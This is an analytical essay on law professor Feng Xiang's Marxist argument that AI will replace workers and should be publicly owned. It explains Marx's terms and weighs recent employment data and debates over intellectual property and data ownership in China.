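# Feng Xiang's Marxist argument about AI, labor and property

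## Feng Xiang's writings on AI and the Marxist terms they use

Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) left in private hands will replace most workers and enrich a small group of owners. Feng concludes that AI must be publicly owned, and that it could then make a planned, communist economy workable.

Feng's reasoning goes back to Karl Marx, who wrote about the machines of the English textile mills in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). Marx held that a machine saves labor whoever owns it, but that ownership determines whether workers gain free time or lose their jobs. Feng applies this to machines that do mental work and, as a lawyer, also considers the property rights behind them.

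Feng holds the Mei Ru'ao chair in law at Tsinghua and worked on intellectual property and the Bible before turning to AI. Intellectual property means legal rights to exclude others from using inventions, works, names or secrets without permission. Feng's English-language book on the Chinese law, *Intellectual Property in China*, was published under the name Peter Feng in 1997, with a second edition in 2003. Feng has also translated large parts of the Bible into Chinese with notes, including the five books of Moses (2006) and the New Testament (2010). The Bible also appears in Feng's legal writing. In *The End of Intellectual Property*, Feng (2012) compares the change that intellectual property law needs to the conversion of Saint Paul on the road to Damascus.

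### The texts and what each is good for

That 2012 article is the earliest of five texts that matter for the argument. Feng delivered it as a keynote speech in November 2011, then published it in English in *International Critical Thought*. It is a signed academic article with references, so it is good evidence of what Feng thought about intellectual property. It covers how the internet and outsourcing have made intellectual property unenforceable, and Feng brought AI into the argument later.

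The second text is not about AI either. In May 2014 Feng answered questions from young legal scholars and students in Wuhan, and a Tsinghua periodical printed a shortened version of the answers as *中国法治与法学出路答客问* ("Answers to Questions on the Way Out for China's Rule of Law and Legal Scholarship"). Feng talks loosely, with jokes and digressions. The dialogue is useful because Feng applies Marx's legal vocabulary to present-day China. Feng does this only in passing in the English texts.

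Feng spoke in March 2018 at a workshop on AI in Beijing, held by the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a research institute. In May the *Washington Post* ran an essay that Feng had adapted from the talk, according to Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor* (2018), a blog post from that month. The essay, *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, is the main text for Feng's AI argument and runs to well under a thousand words. It argues from mass unemployment through public ownership to a planned economy. It is the clearest statement of Feng's position but also the least supported, as newspaper opinion pieces tend to be, with no figures on jobs and no studies cited.

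Feng's book 我是阿尔法 ("I Am Alpha", also *Ego Alpha*), subtitled "On Law and Artificial Intelligence", came out in Beijing the same year. The title comes from the Book of Revelation, where God is the alpha and the omega, the beginning and the end. According to *I am Alpha*, Prabhat Katyayan Mishra's review for the Harvard-Yenching Institute, the first chapter is a partly autobiographical tale. Others deal with the internet's effect on intellectual property law, gaps in China's constitutional order, and the difficulty of holding the country's executive to account. One chapter likens intellectual property to a peacock's tail, which brings prestige but has little practical use. Only the last chapter is mainly about AI, though an earlier one treats its rise as a chance for China to build its own legal system instead of copying Western models. In the last chapter, by Mishra's account, Feng prepares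 the reader for machines that surpass human thinking and proposes universal welfare in a world where scarcity has ended.

Mishra admires the book but calls it a "fragmented narrative devoid of a cohesive central argument". Mishra also writes that Feng "displays a naive sanguinity" about the plan in which AI does the labor, the state owns the AI, and everyone shares the proceeds while pursuing intellectual and creative work. But the one passage on AI that Mishra quotes at length to support this second complaint comes from the 2018 essay, not the book, as the review's footnote shows. The review is therefore decent evidence for the book's shape and tone but weaker evidence for how Feng argues about AI in it, and it doesn't show whether the book makes a fuller case for the plan than the essay does.

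The last of the five texts is also hard to reconcile with the charge of sanguinity. On 20 April 2019 Feng gave a public lecture in Shanghai called "Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?". A week later the newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, which hosted the lecture with East China Normal University, printed an edited report, *冯象：人工智能让我们害怕什么？* ("What About AI Makes Us Afraid?") (Feng, 2019). Much of the report is gloomy. Feng warns of vanishing privacy and of "hard rules", meaning rules built into devices or surroundings that users cannot avoid obeying. Feng told one questioner that a machine that learned self-interest from capitalist society would be the beginning of humanity's destruction. Communism appears near the end as one of two possible directions. The other is a society dominated by companies with monopolies on intellectual property.

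This newspaper report was edited, which limits its use as a source. Feng opens by naming two great challenges, job losses and military AI, but the numbered headings list three different ones: privacy, hard rules, and changes to daily habits and the meaning of life. There is almost no discussion of unemployment, the basis of the whole argument in the 2018 essay. Feng may have changed emphasis, or the editors may have cut that part.

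This lecture is Feng's last known public statement on AI. It draws its examples from the technology of the time, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a Microsoft chatbot called Xiaoice that wrote poems, and above all the smartphone. A graduate student in the audience asked whether Feng's view that AI leads toward communism was a new departure within Marxism or merely filled in details. Feng answered that the new technology was an occasion to test classic theories that people had already accepted, in the spirit of Mao Zedong's essay *On Practice*. His answer implies that Marxism is open to correction by what AI turns out to do.

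### The Marxist terms, in one factory

Feng uses fairly few of Marx's terms, and an imaginary shoe factory with a hundred workers is enough to explain most of them.

The building, the stitching machines, the leather and the software that schedules the shifts are the means of production, the things needed to produce goods apart from human labor. The workers own none of them. They do wage labor, which means they sell their work to the factory's owner for pay. Strictly speaking, they sell what Marx called labor power. Xiao Feng, in *《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示* ("Lessons from the View of Machines in *Capital* for Understanding Uses of AI"), quotes Marx's definition of it as the sum of the physical and mental powers in a living body that a person uses whenever making something useful. (Xiao Feng, whose family name is Xiao, is a philosopher of technology and a different person from Feng Xiang.) Because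 Marx included mental powers in labor power, Xiao can treat AI as the next step after the machines that replaced muscle, and apply Marx's analysis to it with little difficulty.

Suppose that by one o'clock the workers have made shoes worth as much as their pay for the day, after subtracting the cost of leather and machines. Marx called the work before one o'clock necessary labor and the work after it surplus labor. The product of surplus labor goes to the owner. An owner who wants more surplus labor has a reason to hold wages down or to buy machines that shorten the necessary labor.

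The term relations of production covers who owns the means of production, who works for whom, and who receives the product. If robots let ten people make as many shoes as a hundred did, a factory's sole owner can dismiss ninety workers and keep their wages, less the cost of the robots. This loss of jobs to machines is called technological unemployment. If the hundred workers own the factory together, they can use the same robots to keep everyone on and cut the working week to a tenth. Liu Haijun (2021) makes the same point about AI in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("The Civilizing Role of AI and the Paradoxes of Its Development"). Liu argues that AI increases people's free time, but that workers receive this time as unemployment because private ownership separates them from the means of production. Like Feng, Liu proposes replacing private ownership with public ownership.

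The example is simplified. Cheaper shoes may sell in larger numbers, and the ninety workers may find work elsewhere. Marxists and other economists have disagreed about this since Marx's day, and defining the terms does not settle the dispute.

Feng adds a legal point about a second owner, who holds the intellectual property. Feng writes of AI oligarchs who gather rents because their intellectual property rules over the means of production. Suppose the factory's robots run on software that belongs to a technology company, and the factory must pay that company a monthly fee or stop production. Economists call such a fee rent, meaning income received for owning something others must use, beyond any payment for work. The owner of the building and machines now depends on the company that owns the code.

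The remaining terms describe alternatives. Nationalization is the transfer of a firm, technology or resource from private to state ownership. People in a nationalized factory may still work under managers for pay. This matters for Feng's argument because he calls the elimination of wage labor the dream of communism and proposes nationalization as the way to achieve it. In a planned economy, a public authority rather than market prices decides what is produced and who gets it, so a shoe factory would receive a production target instead of estimating demand. The socialist market economy is China's official name for its present system, which has markets and private firms under Communist Party rule and a large state sector. Feng's essay is inconsistent about which system would result, referring to a "planned economy" in one place and a "planned market economy" in another.

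### Bourgeois right and the two phases of communism

Bourgeois right, the hardest of Marx's terms, means formally equal legal rights, such as property and contract, that leave material inequality in place. When a worker signs on at the shoe factory, the law treats worker and owner alike, and either may refuse the contract. But the contract doesn't change the fact that one of them owns a factory and the other has bills due at the end of the month. In the 2014 dialogue, Feng uses the Chinese term, 资产阶级法权, and says that under private ownership, property rights and contracts serve to cover up social injustice.

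Marx's best-known discussion of the idea goes further, and it is in a text about communism, later published as the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*. In 1875 Marx sent the leaders of two German workers' parties critical notes on the draft program for their upcoming merger in the town of Gotha. The draft promised workers the full proceeds of their labor, shared by equal right. Marx replied that a new society would emerge from capitalism still marked by it and would have to go through two phases.

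In the first phase the means of production belong to everyone, and people receive goods according to the work they do. Society first sets aside part of what it produces to replace worn-out machines, expand production, insure against accidents, and pay for administration, schools, health care and support for people who cannot work. Each worker then gets a certificate for the hours they worked, minus those deductions, and uses it to draw from the common stock goods that took the same number of hours to make. Nobody can use the certificates to buy a factory, because individuals can own only consumer goods.

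Suppose two workers at the shoe factory, now publicly owned, each work forty hours a week, and ten of those hours go to the common funds. Each can draw goods worth thirty hours of work. One lives alone and keeps all thirty, while the other supports three children, which leaves seven and a half hours' worth per person. A stronger or quicker worker who gets more done also earns a larger claim. Marx concluded that this equal right is still bourgeois right. The private owner and the income from owning are gone, but applying a single standard to people with different abilities and needs still produces unequal results. He thought this defect was unavoidable at first, because law cannot be more advanced than the economy it belongs to. Article 6 of China's constitution still includes the rule of distribution according to work, alongside other forms of distribution.

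Need replaces work as the measure of what each person receives only in the second, higher phase. Marx held that before this can happen, people must no longer be tied for life to one narrow job, the divide between mental and manual labor must have gone, and work must have become something people want for its own sake. Production must also have grown until wealth is abundant. Then society can adopt the slogan "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs."

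The economist Kou Zonglai (2018), in *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗?* ("AI Has Arrived; Can Communism Be Far Behind?"), reduces this to two conditions, very high productivity and work as people's first need. Work then becomes a benefit rather than a burden. Kou readily accepts that readers may take the article as science fiction. Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, focuses instead on freedom from material necessity, and finds it in both the Confucian and communist traditions.

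Feng proposes to update the slogan by keeping the second half, about needs, and replacing the first half with the inability of an AI economy to provide jobs and a living wage for everyone. This changes the reason for distributing by need. Marx put that stage last because it had to wait for abundance, whereas in Feng's version it comes because wages can no longer support everyone. That could happen before there is abundance. The shoe factory could dismiss its ninety workers years before the country had enough housing or doctors for everyone to take what they need. Paying people according to their work, Marx's arrangement for the years before abundance, would be of little help to those with no work.

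Feng does not discuss the first phase in the essay. The claim that AI will create enough wealth to sustain everyone partly addresses this gap, and in the Shanghai lecture Feng cites Lenin for the view that communism is impossible while science and technology remain undeveloped. But sustaining everyone takes less wealth than abundance does. An economy that could do only that would resemble Marx's first phase more than his higher phase, except that one of the first phase's deductions, the fund for people who cannot work, would have grown until most of the population lived on it.

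## How AI replacing workers is supposed to end capitalism

The steps of Feng's labor argument lie scattered through the 2018 essay. In order, they look like this:

1. AI spreads to every kind of work and causes mass unemployment. This is a prediction.
2. Companies answer to their shareholders, so they replace workers with machines wherever that pays, and do nothing for the people they dismiss. This is a prediction too, though Feng supports it with present behavior, such as Google and Apple keeping profits offshore to avoid tax.
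3. The wealth that the robots create goes to a small group of "data billionaires". This is a prediction.
4. A market economy is tolerable, even if unequal, only while it gives most people jobs. This is a value judgment.
5. Once industry produces only joblessness, the state must step in. This combines a prediction that private companies won't solve the problem with a judgment that someone has to.
6. The demand for universal welfare drives the state to take AI into public ownership. This is a prediction about politics.

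Feng's argument is more defensible if it means that people need communism to avoid something worse, and may still fail to adopt it, than if it means that communism is bound to come. Although he calls mass unemployment inevitable, he also warns of a dystopia "if we don't nationalize AI", and that warning would have little point if the dystopia could not happen.

For that reading to hold, Feng has to show that nothing milder would work, and he barely tries to in the essay. A state can pay for universal welfare by taxing private companies. Feng's remark about offshore profits partly answers this, since companies that dodge taxes today may keep doing so. But a government strong enough to take over the leading AI companies could presumably also make them pay tax. Feng has other reasons for state ownership, involving safety and rent, but those would apply even if everyone had a job.

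### One firm before and after automation

Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and its only cost is 60 in wages, so its owners keep 40. After the firm automates, it pays 15 in wages to its few remaining workers and 25 to whoever owns the AI, and its owners keep 60.

| | Before | After, private AI | After, state-owned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Private AI owner | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| State | 0 | 0 | 25 |
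| Firm's owners | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The workers have lost 45. If the state owns the AI, it receives 25, which replaces a little over half of the lost wages (less in practice, because running AI costs money). The firm keeps its profit of 60 unless the state taxes it. A one-third tax on that profit would raise the missing 20 and leave the firm's owners with the 40 they had at the start. The state could also leave the AI in private hands and raise the full 45 by taxing the combined 85 that the firm and the AI's owner receive.

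If the state were the only supplier of AI, it could charge more than 25. The firm would pay up to 45, because above that its old workers would be cheaper. A fee just under 45 would give the state nearly all the lost wages without a separate tax. This works only if the firm cannot get similar AI elsewhere, for example from abroad. Even then, the owners would keep about 40 and the remaining workers would still work for wages.

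Nationalizing AI alone would not be enough to achieve Feng's aim of ending wage labor and providing for everyone. Feng would bar private companies from owning "core AI platforms" and regulate them more heavily, but never explains who should own the ordinary firms that use the AI. In the example, those firms gain almost as much from automation as the AI's owner does.

### Distribution by need without abundance

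In Feng's version of Marx's slogan, distribution by need arrives with joblessness instead of abundance. Feng replaces the first half of the slogan, which is about what people contribute, with a description of economic failure in which nobody contributes anything. A person's claim to a share then looks a lot like unemployment benefit, because it rests on the lack of jobs and would weaken if the jobs came back.

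Distributing goods by need is also harder when they are scarce. With real abundance, there is enough to meet every need, so nobody has to rank them. A state with 25 to share among people who have lost 45 must decide whose needs come first, and Feng gives no rule for this.

Liu keeps Marx's order, arguing that private property rests on scarcity, first of human bodies under slavery, then of land under feudalism and of machines under capitalism. AI production would end the scarcity of goods, and many people can use the same scientific knowledge at once, so exclusive ownership would lose its purpose. This gives public ownership a firmer basis than joblessness does, but public ownership may then be a very long way off, because AI itself runs on scarce chips, electricity and land.

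Kou closes the gap by redefining the "very high productivity" that communism requires as the point when AI produces more per unit of cost than people do, regardless of what people need. By this definition, abundance arrives at the same time as mass unemployment, which helps an argument like Feng's. But an economy could meet this standard while many people still lacked decent housing.

Feng's larger aim is to abolish wage labor, not work itself. Feng calls wage labor drudgery and wants to free workers from "peddling their time and sweat" to enrich those at the top. Someone with a secure income can still take a job, but doesn't have to accept an employer's terms in order to eat. Dismissal also ends wage labor for the person dismissed, but it takes away their income. AI can therefore bring about only half of what Feng wants, and the other half is an income that doesn't depend on having a job.

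Kou cares more about what people would do all day. Building an AI system costs a lot, but each further use costs little, so AI will replace people wherever firms produce on a large scale. Kou sees three ways people could keep working. A gifted few can invent things that AI can't. Others can work in markets too small to repay the cost of building an AI, such as massage or personal training, though they won't earn much. Work could also become a need in itself. Kou reasons that people who want to work for its own sake may cost a firm less than AI does.

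Kou sees a problem with that third way. People who enjoy their work still have to eat, and AI will eventually cost less than a subsistence wage, so they will need another income. Kou concludes that everyone must own AI and share its proceeds. Kou and Feng agree about ownership, but in Kou's future people keep working alongside the machines because they like it.

### Whether machines or owners cause the job losses

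Feng attributes the change mainly to the technology, writing that AI's "very pervasiveness" will end the dominance of the market. Other Chinese Marxists blame private ownership. Jiang Hongqun (2018), in *无产阶级会沦为无用阶级吗?* ("Will the Proletariat Become a Useless Class?"), responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who predicted that AI would create a huge class of people with no economic value. Jiang replies that AI pushes workers out because capital and labor are opposed under private ownership, as they have been since weavers rioted against ribbon looms in the seventeenth century. But Jiang also gives the technology some weight, granting that AI is worse for workers than earlier machines, which still needed people to perform simple operations.

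Liu makes a sharper case for blaming ownership, arguing that being out of work is a problem only because it leaves people without income. Liu adds that employers benefit from unemployment because job seekers hold down workers' wages and are available when business picks up.

The example of the firm supports Liu's point about income. State ownership of the AI changes who gets the 25, and the state can pass it on to the people who lost their jobs. But state ownership does not restore the 45 in wages, and a publicly owned firm ordered to cut costs would have the same reason to automate.

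Jiang and Liu wrote before ChatGPT. Wang Xingfu, who researches Marxism at Fudan University, wrote *AI时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technical Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the Age of AI", 2025) just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its low-cost models. Wang expects AI to do most human work and lists mass unemployment among the foreseeable risks, but does not treat it as a way to reach communism. Wang wants a social safety net to grow along with the use of AI, and doubts that anyone should pursue AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board. Feng, by contrast, tells readers to celebrate AI's arrival once it is under social control.

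### The same premise without communism

Some non-Marxist writers accept that AI will do nearly all the work, but draw a very different conclusion. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes an essay from another blog, No Set Gauge, that predicts permanent inequality. The essay argues that once AI does all the work, including starting and running companies, nobody will be able to get rich by working. Everyone would have equally good AI advice on investing, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and the gaps between them would never close.

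No Set Gauge also makes a political argument that counts against Feng's last step. Rich countries share their wealth partly because they depend on an educated and productive population, which can demand something in return. If AI does the work, that dependence weakens, and the unemployed may want universal welfare more than ever but have less power to get it. Jiang points to taxi drivers who struck against Uber in 2014 and to American truck drivers who won concessions on self-driving vehicles in 2017. But others still needed those drivers' work, and a strike puts little pressure on anyone when the strikers' work is no longer needed.

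Alexander is less gloomy and thinks it fairly likely that governments will intervene. Voters may tolerate great fortunes while capitalism drives growth but lose patience once the rich no longer contribute anything. Taxes high enough to make fortunes grow more slowly than the economy would eventually make wealth more equal. This would achieve much of what Feng wants while leaving AI in private hands.

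Paul Mason, who wrote *Postcapitalism*, expects AI to end capitalism. His article in The New World, *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, proposes separating income from work, as Feng does. But Mason would do this by weakening property rights in information and shortening working hours, and he rejects both central control and China's state-owned economy as models. So even if Feng is right about jobs, communism is only one of several possible results.

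### Lower prices and new tasks

The main objection to Feng is that he may be wrong about jobs. Machines have destroyed jobs for more than two centuries without causing permanent mass unemployment, because they also lower prices and create new tasks for people. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) cite an estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

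The example of the firm shows how lower prices could help. Suppose the firm's competitors automate too, and competition pushes the price of its output down from 100 to 70. The firm's profit drops to 30, and its customers have 30 more to spend on other things. New jobs appear elsewhere in the economy if they spend it on goods and services that people produce, but few appear if they spend it on things that AI produces.

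Jiang repeats Marx's answer to a version of this objection. Displaced workers can look for jobs in another industry, but after a lifetime in one narrow trade they are worth little outside it. This is a serious point about hardship, and it applies to a fifty-year-old translator as much as to a handloom weaver, but it doesn't show that the total number of jobs must fall, since younger people can train for the new ones.

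Feng does not discuss this objection, but his likely answer is that AI is general. A power loom could weave but could not keep accounts, so people could move from weaving to office work. If AI can learn the new tasks as well as the old ones, displaced workers have no other jobs to move to. Kou gives an economic argument that supports this answer. More capital has usually raised wages because it makes workers more productive, as a sharper axe lets a woodcutter chop more. An AI robot does the chopping itself. As robots become plentiful, their cost limits what any firm will pay a person, and labor's share of income falls. Kou also warns against trusting the historical record too far, with the story of a chicken that learns to expect food whenever its owner rings a bell, until the Christmas when the owner rings the bell and kills it.

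The reply depends on what "general" means. Feng calls AI a general-purpose technology, but economists also use that term for electricity and computers, and neither made people unemployable. Feng needs the much stronger claim that AI will do almost any new task more cheaply than a person would, even after counting the cost of checking its work.

### What has happened to employment so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations by how much of their work a language model could take over. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

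Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is now 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where they use it as an aid.

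Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap narrows when they account for how much education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. Still, in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also find the pattern only among younger workers. They infer that AI has had at most a slight effect on overall unemployment.

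Denmark has better data for isolating AI's effect because researchers there can link surveys of AI use to official records of pay and hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared changes in earnings and hours with and without the adoption of AI chatbots. They found no effect and could rule out any larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. The result is precise, but it covers chatbots up to late 2024, not the later AI agents that can carry out whole tasks by themselves.

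Eight years after the essay, mass unemployment has not arrived. Feng accepts an unequal market as long as it gives most people jobs, and in mid-2026 the American market still did. He gave no date, so he can always answer that it is too early to tell. The trouble among young workers is consistent with the start of his scenario, but also with AI taking over some entry-level tasks and going no further.

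Some direct evidence shows that AI creates new tasks for people, at least for now. In *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which draws on 26,104 European workers who use computers, those who used AI were 12.9 percentage points more likely than similar workers who did not to report that technology had taken over some of their tasks, and 10.1 points more likely to report new ones. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found new work in overseeing AI and fitting it into existing systems. Neither study shows whether the new tasks take up as many hours as the lost ones did.

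Timing makes all of this harder to interpret, because jobs disappear from existing firms before new firms have grown large enough to replace them, as Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, point out. American firms founded in 1978 or later took until 1998 to reach 42 percent of payroll employment. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. American data to early 2026 show no link between an industry's exposure to AI and its job gains or losses. This fits their model, but they admit it would also fit AI having no effect on payrolls.

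Their model cannot settle the argument with Feng because it assumes that every new product needs some paid human maintenance, so new products always bring some new work. Feng's argument requires AI to do the maintenance too.

The evidence from China is thinner and mostly concerns hiring. Li (2025), writing in *China Daily*, describes a report by Peking University and the recruitment platform Zhaopin on job advertisements from 2022 to 2024. Advertisements fell more in occupations that were more exposed to language models. This is a correlation, and fewer advertisements don't necessarily mean fewer jobs. In Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), the Peking University economist Zhang Dandan says companies are holding back on entry-level hiring while overall employment stays stable, much as in the United States.

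*AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) compares the number of AI-related job advertisements in each Chinese city with what people there earned, according to a national household survey. Wages were about 0.2 to 0.3 percent higher for every additional 1,000 advertisements. The gain went to women, mainly in service-oriented jobs, and men saw no measurable change. This is the opposite of what Feng predicts, but the wage data end in 2022, and AI is not necessarily replacing workers in cities where companies are hiring AI specialists.

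## Who should own AI: intellectual property, data and the state

Feng's other reasons for public ownership are rent and safety. In 2018 he accused AI companies of living off rent from their intellectual property, although in 2012 he had said that intellectual property was dying.

### Why cheap copying weakens intellectual property

In the 2012 article Feng calls intellectual property a legal fiction, a monopoly that exists because the state sanctions it. Such a monopoly can survive competition only where copying is difficult and expensive. Feng remembers when the best way to copy a book was by mimeograph, which took skill and a lot of patience. Few businesses could pirate books on any scale, so publishers had few rivals. Now anyone with a phone can copy a book or a film.

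Outsourcing did the same for manufactured goods. American, European and Japanese firms that moved production to China took engineers, designers and managers with them, which narrowed the skill gap that had kept imitations poor. Many counterfeiters were these firms' own contractors or suppliers. Feng thinks weak enforcement helped attract firms to China because it kept costs down, and he expected countries with stricter enforcement to relax it to compete.

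Feng therefore refuses to treat piracy as a Chinese problem. Some commentators expected China to enforce the law once its companies had inventions to protect. Feng replied that the private sector already produced 70 percent of China's output, yet piracy was flourishing as never before. Others blamed Chinese culture. Feng answered that China had largely given up socialism for capitalism, so any resistance to the private ownership of ideas should have been fading.

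All this shows that people were breaking the law on a huge scale, but not that the law was coming to an end, because a company can lose many sales to piracy and still survive on the customers who pay.

### How China got its intellectual property laws

Feng regards China's intellectual property laws as tools for turning a socialist economy into a market one. A national trademark register, set up in 1983, replaced brands that regions and government departments had assigned. The socialist work unit was a workplace that also looked after its members' housing and welfare. The patent system of 1985 helped to dismantle it by turning membership into ordinary employment, in which an invention can count as "work for hire". Copyright, which Feng dates to 1990, also covered works made before the law. People who had written under the ideals of the revolution now had to argue about their work as private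 property, and Feng calls this a way of rewriting modern Chinese history.

Han (2014), in *How the Copyright Law Was (Not) Made*, agrees with Feng that intellectual property was a deliberate part of the market reforms, but disagrees about who pushed for it. Feng writes that trade talks with the United States and China's effort to join the World Trade Organization mainly drove the wording of the laws. Han traces the copyright law to earlier steps taken by China itself. A Chinese delegation visited the World Intellectual Property Organization in 1973, and the Communist Party leader Hu Yaobang approved work on a copyright law in 1979. The United States insisted on copyright clauses in two agreements that year, but raised no complaint about intellectual property until 1985.

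The two accounts are partly compatible. In 1989 China promised the United States that it would protect software under copyright, and its 1990 copyright law did so. Foreign pressure could have shaped that provision even if Chinese reformers had already decided to adopt a copyright law.

Han's history fits less well with the idea that copyright broke with socialism. Publishers kept paying authors even in the most anti-market years after 1949. Four ministries and agencies held up the copyright bill in 1987 over its cost, estimating that China would owe foreign owners $600 million a year, mostly for textbooks. The copyright administration replied with an estimate of $3 million. Han found no record of significant opposition on political grounds. Patents met more resistance, and Deng Xiaoping had to step in several times. But Feng's claim about work units concerns patents, so a history of the copyright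 law can't settle it.

The years since 2012 have gone against Feng's forecast. In March of that year, the month his article appeared, the copyright administration published a draft that would have let anyone make a new recording of a song, for a fee, three months after its release. As Han recounts, record producers and famous songwriters attacked the clause, and the administration dropped it. These were Chinese businesses demanding stronger rights, as the commentators Feng dismissed had expected. The government is still adding to the laws. Its *2026年知识产权强国建设推进计划* (2026) ("Plan for Building a Strong Intellectual Property Country"), republished by the Japanese trade organization JETRO, assigns ministries to revise the rules on trademarks, chip layouts, plant varieties and defense patents. The plan doesn't prove that anyone will obey these rules, but the government clearly doesn't regard making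 them as beating a dead horse, as Feng put it.

### Whether AI companies can still collect rent

In 2018 Feng wrote that the AI oligarchs' intellectual property "rules over the means of production". Mishra finds both the decline of intellectual property and the power of the companies that own it in Feng's book from the same year, so Feng had not simply changed his mind. In the 2019 lecture he also calls intellectual property a very effective weapon between competitors, since its owner can sue a rival and force it to pay. That removes some of the contradiction, because a rival company is easy to find and has money, even though a record company can't sue every listener.

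The 2012 article suggests a better way to reconcile the two claims. If intellectual property fails wherever copying is easy, a company can protect itself by keeping the original away from customers. Viewers can copy a film once it reaches them, but an AI company can keep its model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it learned in training, on its own servers and send customers only the answers. The company's control then rests on secrecy, and on the computing power and data that a rival would need to build something as good. Feng counts trade secrets as intellectual property, so the 2018 wording is defensible, but the legal right would be worth much less if the weights leaked.

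Some companies publish their weights, which makes it possible to test this explanation. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long each major open-weight model trailed the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has not narrowed steadily, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Raschka adds that the closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so their real lead may be longer.

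A lead of a few months has some value, but it can't support a permanent charge on the whole economy. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges half as much for the model as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes investors' fear that good, cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity and wreck the leading labs' profit margins. If that happened, the fee of 25 in the earlier automated-firm example would fall toward the cost of running the AI.

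Running it is expensive, though. Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters (its weights), and few people own hardware that can handle it. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot itself ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. Moonshot could stop publishing weights whenever that suited it better, and it can keep its training data secret.

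So Feng's claim about rent is partly right. Copyright and patents contribute little to that rent, and secrecy gives the leading companies only a temporary advantage. The owners of chips and data centers may have a more lasting advantage, which comes from ordinary ownership of machines, like a mill owner's in Marx's day. A government that wanted to end the rent would achieve more by taking over data centers than by abolishing intellectual property.

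### Data as payment and rules nobody can refuse

In the Shanghai lecture, Feng describes the AI business model as the opposite of intellectual property. A copyright owner forbids copying and charges for permission, while a platform company offers its service free or nearly free in exchange for personal information. Feng treats this exchange as a contract in which the data is the user's payment. The company uses the data to build databases, which it can resell or use to develop new products.

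If data belonged to the people it describes, as would seem natural, Feng says Facebook would need contracts with hundreds of millions of people and couldn't operate. In 2019 the law didn't settle who owned data. Feng argued that it was already property in practice, because companies traded it every day. In his view, anything people can trade has the status of property and lacks only explicit protection.

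The "explicit protection" that Feng treats as a detail is most of what the companies were missing. Someone who sells data can hold the buyer to their contract, but property also gives its owner rights against strangers, such as a competitor who gets a copy.

Feng illustrates hard rules with the iron railings that run down the middle of many Chinese roads. A traffic law has to be taught and enforced, whereas a railing keeps each car on its own side. Smartphone users face similar rules, because they must press "agree" or go without the service. Legislators are supposed to consult the public, but companies write most of these rules alone. Feng expects companies to write rules that raise their profits and widen the gap between rich and poor.

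But the railing in Feng's example belongs to the government. Public ownership would change who writes the hard rules but would not make them easier to refuse, and a user who disliked the state's terms might have no competitor to switch to.

Feng sees two possible directions at the end of the lecture, corporate monopoly and communism. Communism depends on the state nationalizing data and being deeply involved in writing the rules. He sounds less certain about it than the 2018 essay suggests. Earlier in the lecture, he says that heavy government involvement in business is bad for a healthy socialist market economy, and he also recommends the milder remedies of regulation and self-discipline within the industry.

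### What China has done with data since

China has followed neither direction. In *Constructing a Basic System for Data* (2022), the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, avoided the question of who owns data by dividing ownership into separate rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to "operate" data products, which includes licensing them to others. Different parties can have different rights over the same data. For example, a bus company could hold its passenger records while a software firm analyzed them and a third firm sold the resulting forecasts.

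Under the policy, companies may earn money from the data their own business produces, but they need a person's authorization to use personal data. They may not rely on "blanket authorization" or forced consent, which partly addresses Feng's complaint about the "agree" button. The policy calls for "new relations of production" suited to digital technology, but also gives the market the decisive role in allocating resources.

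An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, explained the reasoning to Pan (2022), a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua. The official said that data challenges the traditional system of property because it can be copied without limit at almost no cost. Feng had started from the same fact in 2012 and concluded that property rights would give way, but the government decided to create new ones.

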